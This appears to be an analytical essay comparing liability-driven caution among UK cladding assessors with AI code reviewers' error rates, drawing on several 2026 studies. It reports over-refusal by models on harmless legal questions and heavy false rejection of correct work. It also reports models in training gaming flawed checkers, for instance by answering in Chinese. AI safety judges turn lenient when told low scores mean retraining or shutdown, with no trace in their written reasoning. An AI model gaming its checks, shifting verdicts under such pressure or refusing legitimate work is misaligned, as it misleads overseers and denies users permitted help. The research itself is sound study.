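This could have been the test that the steel studies lack. Researchers could have compared the share of walls that assessors failed with and without state insurance, and had other engineers reinspect a sample of the walls. Nobody seems to have done so. The scheme closed in October 2023, after only 13 months, because the government found that private insurers were by then offering better cover at competitive prices.

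Comparing forms from before and after the scheme would not have isolated its effect, because the standard had also changed. In early 2022 the government withdrew its advice to building owners, which had encouraged checks on blocks of any height. A new code of practice, PAS 9980, set out how assessors should weigh the fire risk of a wall as a whole, and Fire Safety Matters' *DLUHC issues guidance on EWS 1 PI insurance* notes that RICS amended the form in March to match. Assessors could now point to a published method if someone challenged a pass. The experience of American doctors who moved towards a national standard of care suggests that this kind of change can matter as much as a change in the penalty, and here it came six months before the insurance.

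### What the inspections found

Some of the caution was justified. When the housing secretary told lenders to stop treating the problem as widespread, he also said that some medium-rise blocks might need repairs, according to Birketts' *Plans to dispense with requirement for EWS1 for buildings below 18 metres* (2021). The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2024 that officials expected 9,000 to 12,000 blocks above 11 metres to need cladding work. By that summer, officials had identified fewer than 5,000.

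These figures include medium-rise blocks like those the experts wanted to exempt from the form, so some of the walls that nobody inspected after 2021 probably were dangerous. The figures do not show that the form was a good way to find dangerous walls, because the government's count comes from several sources and an assessor's report that a wall needs work is a judgment by someone with a reason to be cautious. Measuring assessors' errors would require reinspecting both walls that had failed, to count false rejections, and walls that had passed, to count missed defects. The 2021 experts recommended an audit of fire risk assessments, and the insurance scheme did include checks that assessors had followed PAS 9980. Such checks can show whether an assessor used the right method, but two assessors can follow the same method and still set different thresholds.

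## How often AI reviewers reject correct work

Researchers can check an AI code reviewer's verdicts by running the code, whereas nobody has reinspected the walls that British assessors passed and failed. Several teams ran such checks in 2026. They attached no penalty to wrong approvals or wrong rejections, so their results show how cautious AI reviewers are by default.

### Matched pairs of circuits

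Engineers design computer chips by writing code, often in a language called Verilog, and test it in simulations, which are slow and expensive. An AI reviewer could screen the code first. To measure how reliable that would be, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) collected 114 pairs of short Verilog modules. The modules in each pair have the same specification, but one works and the other has a bug. In 97 pairs the bug was a real mistake by an AI code generator, and in the other 17 an engineer planted it. Twelve models judged the modules one at a time as "correct" or "buggy", without running them.

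Pairing sound and faulty versions of the same design makes a reviewer's two error rates comparable. In an unpaired collection, the faulty code may come from harder problems, so a reviewer may miss many bugs because the problems are hard and not because it is lenient. Pairs also reveal when a reviewer rejects nearly everything. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 112 of the 114 bugs but judged both modules correctly in only 46 pairs, because it also rejected many of the correct modules.

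| Model | Missed bugs (of 114) | False rejections (of 114) | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (extended thinking) | 3 | 2 | 108 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 108 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 107 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 17 | 96 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 18 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 44 | 66 |
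| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 61 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 41 |
| **All twelve** | **59** | **325** | |

Together the models rejected 24% of the correct modules and missed 4% of the bugs. Llama 3.3 made about half of the misses, and without it the ratio of false rejections to misses rises from 5.5 to almost 10. The best models, though, made the two errors about equally often. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, made two false rejections and missed four bugs, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

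The standard two-bell-curve model of a reviewer's evidence helps to separate caution from poor judgment. If it describes GPT-4.1, the curves are 1.9 standard deviations apart, and the cut-off matches that of a reviewer who expects half the modules to be faulty and considers a missed bug nine times as bad as a false rejection. The implied ratio is about 4 for GPT-5.4 and below 1 for Haiku 5.5. Llama 3.3's ratio is only about 1.2, but its curves are just 0.9 standard deviations apart, so its problem is difficulty telling faulty modules from correct ones rather than excess caution.

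These ratios describe the models' behaviour but not its cause. A model that expected most modules to be faulty would behave the same way as one that gave heavy weight to avoiding missed bugs. Mahmud's instructions may also have encouraged suspicion, since they warned the models not to assume that valid syntax meant correct code but did not warn them against assuming that code was faulty.

Errors in the test can also distort the results. Mahmud removed six more pairs because the supposedly buggy module worked and had failed only because of simulator quirks. Those six pairs had produced another 59 apparent misses, as many as the other 114 pairs combined. Tests that rely on artificial bugs have the opposite problem, making reviewers look better at catching faults than they are. On 42 designs that had both a real AI-written bug and an artificial one, the models missed the real bug 28 times out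 of 504 and the artificial one only 9 times out of 504, while false rejections hardly changed.

### Why models reject sound code

Some of the rejections in Mahmud's test came from misapplied rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, rejected a working multiplier with 98% confidence on the grounds that the circuit would cut a result to four bits, when Verilog's rules widen it to eight. Other models rejected modules for breaking timing or reset-style requirements that were not in the specification, or for using legal features of newer versions of the language. All twelve models rightly rejected one module that was labeled correct but did not match its specification.

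Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found similar causes in ordinary software. They gave five models from 2024 and 2025 more than 700 small Python tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. They then sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by the main reason given:

| Reason the model gave | Share of false rejections |
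|---|---|
| The logic is wrong, often with no example of a failure | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task does not contain | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, such as "less than" for "at most" | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model has misread | 11.7% |
| All others, including style and speed | 12.8% |

Human reviewers who reject too much often do so over matters of taste, but these models mostly claimed that working code was broken, which is easier to check. Jin and Chen asked each model for a corrected version of the code and ran both versions on the same tests. They overturned the rejection if the two behaved alike or if the "correction" broke something. The average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on one set of tasks and from 69.0% to 28.9% on another, with slightly more missed bugs. Part of the improvement comes from including the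 benchmark's own tests, which largely define what counts as correct. A team whose software has less thorough tests would gain less.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Jin and Chen found that some AI reviewers make more mistakes when they have to explain themselves, whereas people make fewer when they must justify how they reached a judgment. When GPT-4o had only to answer yes or no, it rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions on HumanEval, a common set of programming tasks. The rate rose to 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 73.2% when it had to follow a "no" with both an explanation and a fix. Compared with the yes-or-no prompt, the fullest prompt added 77 false rejections and caught four more bugs, which cut the rate of missed bugs from 2.4% to zero. Critics of liability predict this pattern, but here a change in the prompt's wording produced it without any penalty.

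The effect was much smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct solutions on HumanEval when it had to explain its answer. Some models may treat a request for a fix as evidence of an error.

The order of the answer also matters. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation could not affect it. Mahmud's standard format did the same, and in 15 cases a model gave a verdict and then argued its way to the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4 called one module correct, worked through its logic and ended by calling it buggy. Mahmud then asked the models to trace the circuit step by step before they gave a verdict:

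| Model | False rejections, verdict first | False rejections, reasons first | Missed bugs, verdict first | Missed bugs, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 18.4% | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 15.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Gemma became better at telling sound modules from buggy ones, rejecting far fewer sound modules and missing no more bugs. The two GPT models mostly changed by requiring stronger evidence before rejecting a module. In the bell-curve model, GPT-4.1's separation rose only from 1.9 to 2.2, while its implied cost ratio fell from 9 to about 1.7. A team that cares mainly about missed bugs might prefer the old format. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

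Putting the reasons before the verdict raised the three models' accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points, even without the instruction to trace the circuit. Adding the instruction but keeping the verdict first lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Mahmud had three models judge every module five times, with some randomness, and took each model's majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. Repetition made little difference because at least 93% of the modules got the same verdict all five times. A model that misapplies a Verilog rule usually does so every time, so a second opinion is useful only if it comes from a different reviewer. Even then, a majority vote of three different models only matched the best single one.

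### Programs that reject everything

An AI system can also review work by writing a program, called a verifier, that passes or fails each solution. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 222 tasks, including fixing software, calling online tools and handling a bank customer's request. Each model wrote a verifier for each task, and the researchers ran the verifiers on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions that the models had never seen. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 30% to 79% of the valid solutions and 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but its verifiers rejected 33% of the valid solutions.

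In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 88% and 96% of these false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate batch from GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the verifiers rejected every solution.

One of Astra's verifiers checked how an agent handled a credit card request. The verifier's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless look-up that the bank's rules allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Astra had tested the verifier on a solution of its own, which did not use the look-up, but that test failed for another reason. In other cases Astra's own solution passed, but it shared the verifier's mistaken assumption.

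A reviewer with a low threshold for rejection rejects sound items that look doubtful. The threshold model describes these verifiers badly because they applied a wrong rule to everything. Giving Astra more time to reason changed its acceptance and rejection rates by less than three percentage points. A designer can detect a verifier that rejects everything by testing it on one solution known to be correct, but this test misses a verifier that accepts that solution and wrongly rejects the alternatives.

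### Where AI reviewers pass too much

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found that AI reviewers passed wrong work more often than they rejected correct work. They gave three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, 35 correct and 55 wrong changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, and each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort. They passed the change in 290 of 495 reviews of wrong changes (59%) and rejected it in 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones (9%). More effort helped Opus, which passed 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort.

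The setup explains part of this. Every wrong change had already passed the project's ordinary tests, so the sample contained only faults that are hard to spot. The models were told to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checks behaviour that the developers' request may not require, so a reviewer who passed those was arguably right. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose coding software has a second AI model review each change, but the result does not make such reviewers look good.

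The reviewers' leniency would still matter in ordinary use. Shen and colleagues count about one in six AI-written Django changes that pass the ordinary tests as wrong. Out of 1,000 such changes, reviewers with these error rates would pass about 98 wrong ones and reject about 71 correct ones.

Haiku 5.5 took part in both experiments. It missed 4 of 114 bugs in the Verilog modules and passed between 51% and 78% of the wrong Django changes, depending on effort. Caution therefore depends at least as much on the kind of fault and the instructions as on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 58 studies of automatic checkers. Checkers that compare an answer with a key by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance because they treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Language models that judge answers mostly err by accepting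 wrong ones. In one study of mathematics problems, a model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

### When people stop reading the warnings

Mahmud warns that engineers will learn to ignore a reviewer that raises many false alarms, but has not tested this. The evidence for it comes from older warning systems. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of its drug-safety alerts. Engineers at Coverity, which sold a program that searches code for bugs, wrote in 2010 that customers tended to ignore the tool once more than about 30% of its reports were false.

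Whether an AI reviewer crosses such a line depends on how common bugs are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 modules are faulty. With the error rates in Mahmud's test, GPT-5.4 would flag about 96 of the faulty modules and 261 sound ones, so 73% of its warnings would be false. Haiku 5.5 would flag about as many faulty modules but only 16 sound ones, so 14% of its warnings would be false. If engineers then skip GPT-5.4's warnings, the bugs it flagged reach the chip anyway, so a lower threshold for flagging can increase both false alarms and missed bugs.

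### False rejections in training

AI developers also use reviewers' verdicts to train other models. The model in training attempts a task several times, a reviewer passes or rejects each attempt, and the training makes the passed attempts more likely. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a rejection 0. If f is the reviewer's false-rejection rate and m its rate of missed defects, a sound attempt earns 1 − f on average and a faulty one earns m. The difference between the two is the useful signal:

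$$J = 1 - f - m$$

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. With the short prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval solutions and passed 2.4% of the buggy ones, so J was 0.71. With the fullest prompt, it passed no buggy solutions but rejected 73.2% of the correct ones, so J was 0.27 and its reviews would have supplied less than 40% as much signal. In Mahmud's test, putting the reasons first raised GPT-4.1's J from 0.39 to 0.72.

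Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects a common training method that compares attempts at the same task. If J is above 0, the model improves, but a smaller J makes it improve more slowly. If J is 0, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. They tested this by training a small model to write Python while randomly flipping some of its rewards, and found that training helped when J was positive and hurt when J was negative.

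In their theory, a model trained with a noisy reviewer learns more slowly but eventually becomes as good as one trained with a perfect reviewer. Real training runs end before the model catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same experiments, with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were missed defects, compared with 20.8 with no errors. For training, then, a reviewer that rejects too much is somewhat better than an equally noisy one that passes too much.

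Random flips are too generous a model of an AI reviewer's mistakes, though. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also trained models on randomly corrupted rewards, acknowledges that its controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots. Mahmud's repeated sampling suggests that most of an AI reviewer's errors are persistent. A model in training can learn to work around such errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. A code generator whose reviewer insists on an invented reset style would presumably learn that style.

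Persistent misses can do more damage, because the model learns to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. In another experiment, a verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced the model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. A verifier that rejects everything cannot mislead the model in this way, but it gives every attempt the same reward, so J is zero. If a third of the verifiers are like that, as in GPT-6 Astra's batch, the model learns nothing from a third of its tasks.

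## What AI models do when errors are penalised

The tests of AI code reviewers penalised neither type of error. A "liability-style penalty" could be a penalty stated in the prompt, one built into training, or legal liability for the firm that sells or runs the reviewer. Each works differently, because a model has no savings, licence or career to lose.

A penalty for errors stated in the prompt is an instruction, much like a hospital protocol that requires nurses to refer every patient with chest pain. The model loses nothing by ignoring it, so the penalty's effect depends on whether the model follows the instruction. Insurance, limited wealth and fear of losing a client make human reviewers more lenient, but they don't weaken the penalty's effect on a model.

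A penalty in training can change a model's behaviour without the model understanding it. The developer deducts more points for a missed defect than for a false rejection, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring verdicts more likely. When the model later reviews real work, nobody deducts points, but it still favours the kinds of verdict that scored well in training.

Legal liability falls on the firm that picks the model, writes the prompt and decides how long the model may reason, so the auditor's threshold formula describes the firm better than it describes the model.

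### Stating the cost of a missed emergency

The emergency-triage study by Yamin and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, is the most direct test of stated penalties for errors. It started from a finding by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recommended emergency care for only 48% of patients who clearly needed it and about 10% of those who did not. The service might have lacked medical knowledge, or it might have had a high threshold for recommending emergency care.

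To tell these apart, Yamin and colleagues gave the same written cases to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a yes-or-no decision. They then asked for the decision again, giving a cost for each type of error, such as 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless visit, and told the model to minimise the expected cost. The ratio of the two costs ranged from 1:100 to 100:1.

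The models the researchers highlight rated a randomly chosen emergency as more likely to be an emergency than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time, so medical knowledge was not the main problem. GPT-5-mini, the small model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, improved when the costs of errors were stated. With a ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

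This counts against the prediction that penalties mainly add false rejections. In the simple threshold model, lowering the threshold always adds some, but it can add almost none in two cases. The AI model may rank patients so well that nearly everyone just below the old threshold is an emergency. Or its earlier decisions may have been inconsistent with its own probability estimates, so that stating the penalties made them more consistent. ChatGPT Health showed signs of such inconsistency, since it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals.

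However, only 64 of the 576 cases were emergencies, and these appear to come from just four scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. A larger set of 1,248 cases included 640 emergencies, though for most of these the doctors had been unsure whether the patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. On this set, with the same ratios, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 30% more emergencies and made only marginally more needless referrals.

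About half the cases in the larger set were emergencies, a far higher share than a public service would see. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users have an emergency, and that a stated penalty raises the share caught from 42% to 55% while the rate of needless referrals rises by one percentage point. The service then catches six or seven more emergencies and sends nine or ten more people to hospital unnecessarily. The prediction holds by count but fails badly by rate, and few people would call this a bad trade.

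Other models had less room to improve. With no stated penalty for errors, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the clear emergencies and needlessly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. Each missed at most four of the 64 emergencies, so a heavier penalty for misses could do little except increase needless referrals. The benefit of stating a penalty therefore depends on how the model performs without one, as it does for a human reviewer.

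Models differed in how closely they followed the stated ratio. Yamin and colleagues worked out the ratio that best explained each model's decisions, given its own probability estimates, and compared it with the one in the prompt. The two ratios stayed close over most of the range for GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering. When GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models answered without reasoning, the ratio implied by their decisions barely changed as the prompt's ratio changed. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios, much like the listeners in the tone-detection experiments.

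### Penalties that models ignore

A much more pessimistic result comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They gave ten models exam questions and let them answer or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost a penalty that ranged up to 100 points. If the penalty is λ, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least:

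$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 10 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was about 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. At that confidence, answering loses 4.4 points on average, so it should have abstained from most of the questions. But the models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty.

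Wang and colleagues then used the formula to decide, from each model's stated confidence, whether it should answer or abstain. On their scale, a model that always abstains scores 0 and one that answers everything wrongly scores nearly −1. For penalties of 10 or more on the hardest questions, GPT-5-mini scored −0.54 with its own decisions and would have scored −0.09 with the formula. All ten models would have done better with the formula, although none would have beaten a model that always abstained. Telling the models to use their confidence and abstain when unsure hardly changed their behaviour.

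Models can also respond to a stated cost in the wrong direction. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They gave the models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. The prompts used three phrasings and 11 cost ratios between 1:20 and 20:1.

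A model that weighs penalties properly should lean more towards "high" when the relative penalty for a missed case rises from 2 to 20, and more towards "low" when the relative penalty for a false alarm does. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed this test. The two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, passed with the original phrasing but failed with both paraphrases. When the prompt called a missed diagnosis "X-fold more serious" than an unnecessary alert, a larger X wrongly moved the Qwen model towards "low". Several combinations shifted the same way whichever penalty increased, which suggests that they reacted to the size of the number and not to its meaning.

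Liu and colleagues could recover each woman's risk from the models' internal activations about as accurately as standard statistical methods predict it from the records. They could also tell from the activations which error the prompt penalised more heavily. A good decision requires combining the two, which the models mostly did not do. The models were also cautious by default. When the prompt mentioned no penalty, they flagged 51% to 72% of the women who did not develop diabetes.

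### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Decision | Stated costs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | Whether a patient needs emergency care | Miss to false alarm, 1:100 to 100:1 | Mostly correct; weak in small models without reasoning |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether to answer a question or abstain | Penalty for a wrong answer, up to 100 | Almost no abstention at any penalty |
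| Liu and colleagues | Whether diabetes risk is high or low | Miss to false alarm, 1:20 to 20:1 | Correct in 2 of 12 combinations |

Reasoning explains part of the difference. To apply a cost ratio, a model has to estimate a probability, work out the threshold and compare the two. Liu and colleagues took each verdict from the first word of the answer, so the models could not write out these steps first, and their models date from 2024. The small models in the triage study failed similarly when they answered without reasoning. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios even with minimal reasoning, so a capable enough model may not need to write out the steps.

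But reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the models that did not abstain also reasoned before answering. GPT-5-mini was tested in both the triage and the abstention studies, and acted on the stated penalties in one but not the other.

The two tasks differ because "yes" and "no" are both answers in triage, while abstaining means giving no answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that training and leaderboards, which reward correct answers, have led models to always attempt an answer. The models were also overconfident when judging their own work, which gave them little reason to abstain. On the hardest questions, GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

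An AI reviewer's job is closest to triage, because it judges a case from outside and must choose between two verdicts. The triage study also tested the most recent models, so it is the best guide to what a capable reviewer would do when told the penalty for errors. The other two studies show that a cheaper model or different wording may not give the same result.

### When someone else bears the consequence

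A prompt can also mention consequences for someone other than the reviewer. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges to label the same 1,520 responses "safe" or "unsafe", with and without an added passage about what would happen to the model that wrote them. One version said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be shut down, and a third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

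The figures below are simple averages of the three judges' results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They show the percentage of responses that the judges called unsafe:

| Response | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 11.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Borderline harmful | 36.8 | 30.5 | 32.5 | 29.8 |
| Overtly harmful | 85.4 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 82.4 |

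The threat of retraining lowered false rejections of safe responses by 2.7 percentage points and raised misses of overtly harmful ones by 3.2, as a higher threshold for rejection would. Verdicts on borderline responses changed most. The largest single change was in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, whose rejection rate for borderline responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned wider release.

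An auditor who worries that a warning will sink a struggling client faces a similar pressure, because rejection harms the party under review. The resemblance is limited, though, because these judges became more lenient whichever consequence the prompt mentioned. Wider release makes a wrong pass more dangerous, so a judge that weighed consequences should have become stricter when the prompt mentioned it.

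The effect was weaker on a second set of requests, where DeepSeek-R1 called safe responses unsafe slightly more often after every version of the passage. The researchers also counted several unchanged results as lenient. Their most useful finding for anyone who monitors a reviewer is that a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, even though the threshold had moved.

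Legal language can make models more cautious. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked four small models harmless questions on topics such as violence and crime. When the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a supreme court, refusals rose by 2 to 20 times, except in Qwen 3, which almost never refused.

They also asked the models for information from real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs without the legal introduction and 69.0% with it. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none either way.

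Each refusal was a false rejection because the questions were harmless. But the prompt mentioned no lawsuit or penalty, and the models may have treated an unverifiable claim of authority as an attempt to get round their safety rules. For Gemma and Apertus, a Swiss model, the legal introductions produced more refusals than a prompt that openly tried to switch those rules off. The researchers did not test harmful questions, so it is unknown whether the extra refusals came with fewer misses. A model that declines a lawyer's request is also more like a doctor who turns a patient away than a reviewer who rejects faulty work.

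The closest thing to a penalty on the reviewer itself is extra work. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In one test, the model was told it would have to repair any solution it reported as faulty. Qwen3.6-27B's false rejection rate was about 3 percentage points higher than when it expected to do a repair whatever it reported, whereas a tired person might have reported fewer faults to avoid the work. This model does not seem motivated to avoid work, which is a reason to doubt that it would try to avoid a fine.

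In their main experiment, the researchers left the penalties for errors unchanged and added text to the model's context before it checked a new solution. The text was a record of the model's own earlier check and repair of a different solution. Compared with unrelated text of similar length, this record lowered false rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across three models and five wordings. Compared with no earlier text, the primary wording lowered false rejections by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points on the three models, and lowered the share of faulty solutions caught by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. The models had become less ready to reject solutions, and the researchers detected no change in the models' ability to tell correct solutions from faulty ones.

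Leniency helped in this case. One of the researchers examined 50 of one model's false rejections from before the change and judged 41 plainly wrong. But a firm that adds a repair step to its software could unintentionally move its reviewer's threshold by several points, which makes the effect of any deliberate penalty harder to isolate.

### Building the cost into training

If small models cannot apply a stated cost, a developer can train them to do so. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 20 datasets covering subjects such as loans, illness and equipment failure. They asked the model for a probability in each case, then trained it to repeat that probability when the prompt stated the costs, and to choose the action with the lower expected cost.

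In one example, a student may drop out of university. The penalty is 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so offering support has the lower expected penalty when the probability of dropout is above 9.1%.

Before training, between a quarter and a half of each model's short answers contradicted the probability the model had just given. Stating the penalties for errors also changed the probability, by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence about the student or the loan was the same. A reviewer whose probabilities shift in this way can count the penalty twice, like the auditors in Allen Blay's experiment.

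Training reduced both faults, and the improvement mostly carried over to subjects the models had not seen. It carried over less well to new ways of describing the costs. When training excluded a whole family of descriptions, such as bets or insurance premiums, between 16% and 43% of short answers still contradicted the models' own estimates. Training models to write out the calculation worked better on familiar descriptions, but on some unfamiliar ones it did worse than asking an untrained model to reason.

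The models also learned to detect when a prompt left out one of the costs. Untrained models that gave short answers correctly identified which cost, if any, was missing in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so at least 93% of the time. This would be valuable in a reviewer, since the correct threshold depends on both costs.

But a model can act consistently with its estimates and still be wrong. Suppose the threshold is 9.1% and a trained model estimates a 5% chance that a program has a bug. It will pass the program, and if there is a bug, it will miss it. The researchers measured whether actions matched estimates, not how many defects the models missed or how many sound cases they rejected.

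Training a model with fixed penalties is closer to liability than teaching it to follow stated penalties. A developer could deduct 10 points for each missed defect and 1 for each false rejection without telling the model. The model would then learn a single cut-off suited to the mix of sound and faulty items in its training data.

Suppose half the training items are faulty and missed defects are penalised 10 times as heavily as false rejections. The model learns to reject an item even when the evidence favours soundness by almost ten to one. If only a tenth of real items are faulty, that cut-off would be correct only if missed defects were penalised 90 times as heavily. In the earlier worked example, with 900 sound items, 100 faulty ones and a separation of 1.5, the correct cut-off gives 223 false rejections and 21 missed defects. The cut-off learned from a half-faulty set gives about 705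 false rejections and 1 missed defect.

A penalty that looks moderate can produce extreme caution if faults are more common in the training set than in practice, as they may be when a developer collects matched pairs of sound and faulty work. Telling the model how common faults really are might correct this, but a model that has learned a fixed habit may not use the information. Charles Elkan's paper on cost-sensitive learning recommends training on the natural mixture of cases and accounting for the penalties afterwards, by setting a threshold on the model's probability estimates.

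### When the firm is liable

A firm can do what Elkan recommends even if penalties in the prompt have no effect on its model's answers. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues describe how a hospital could do this. The hospital collects a modest number of cases that its doctors have reviewed and decides how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. It asks the model for a probability in each case and finds the threshold that would have given the lowest total of errors, weighted by their severity. Software then applies that threshold to the model's estimates in later cases.

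Choosing a threshold from reviewed cases also works when a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as the model still ranks riskier patients higher and its errors stay the same over time. Most of the models in the triage study were poorly calibrated. For example, more than 10% of the patients to whom a model assigned a 10% chance of an emergency might have one.

Liability would affect the cost ratio the firm chooses. Suppose one missed bug in 50 leads to a claim of $1 million, so each miss costs the firm $20,000 on average, and each false rejection costs it $50 in lost goodwill. The cost ratio is then 400 and the firm's best threshold is 0.25%, so it would flag almost everything. Software contracts often limit what a customer can recover. If the limit is $10,000, a missed bug costs the firm $200 on average, the ratio falls to 4 and the best threshold rises to 20%.

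Liability also gives the firm, but not the model, a reason to pay for better evidence. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri switched on reasoning in two models, false rejections fell from 18.5% to 6.3% in one and from 23.2% to 5.9% in the other. The models produced about 18 times as much text, which the firm running them would have to pay for. Such spending is the most plausible way for a penalty to reduce missed defects without adding false rejections.

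However, writing the ratio down carries a legal risk. Yamin and colleagues recommend that prompts state in ordinary language how much worse one error is than the other. A plaintiff's lawyer could show jurors the prompt and argue that the firm had put a price on the patient's life. In mock-jury experiments published in 2000, Kip Viscusi found that jurors tended to punish companies more severely if the companies had weighed the cost of a safety measure against its benefits. A firm that expects this may leave the trade-off unstated and accept the model's default threshold.

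### An experiment that would test the prediction

None of these experiments penalises a reviewer's mistakes and then measures both of its error rates on finished work. The triage study comes closest, but its models judged patients rather than finished work, and it has few independent emergencies. Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured error rates on both faulty and sound solutions, but penalised neither kind of error.

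Combining the two designs would give a proper test. Researchers would show every reviewer the same set of programs, some with known faults and some sound ones that have passed thorough tests. To distinguish a 10% false-rejection rate from a 15% one, they would need roughly 700 sound programs per condition if each condition used different programs, and fewer if all conditions used the same ones. A similar number of faulty programs would be enough to compare rates of missed defects.

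One group of reviewers would see prompts that state cost ratios from 1 to 50, in several wordings, and vary whether the user, the firm or the reviewer itself pays. If only the ratio matters, changing who pays should make no difference. A control group would see text of the same length that doesn't mention costs, because any added context can move the threshold.

A second group would start as identical copies of one model and be trained with different penalties. Some copies would lose 1 point for either a missed defect or a false rejection. Others would lose 10 points for a missed defect and 1 for a false rejection. A third set would lose 10 for either error, to test whether larger penalties for both make the model better at telling faulty work from sound work without making it quicker to reject. The training items would need the same share of faults as real work.

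For each reviewer, the researchers would record how often it rejects sound programs, how often it approves faulty ones, the probability of a fault it gives when asked separately, and how much it reasons before answering. The error rates and the probability would show whether a penalty changed the reviewer's threshold for rejecting a program or distorted its estimate of the risk. The amount of reasoning would show whether the penalty made it put in more effort. The researchers should also restate the results for a realistic mixture of work, in which perhaps one program in ten is faulty, because a test with equal numbers of sound and faulty programs would understate how many sound programs are rejected for each extra fault that added caution catches.
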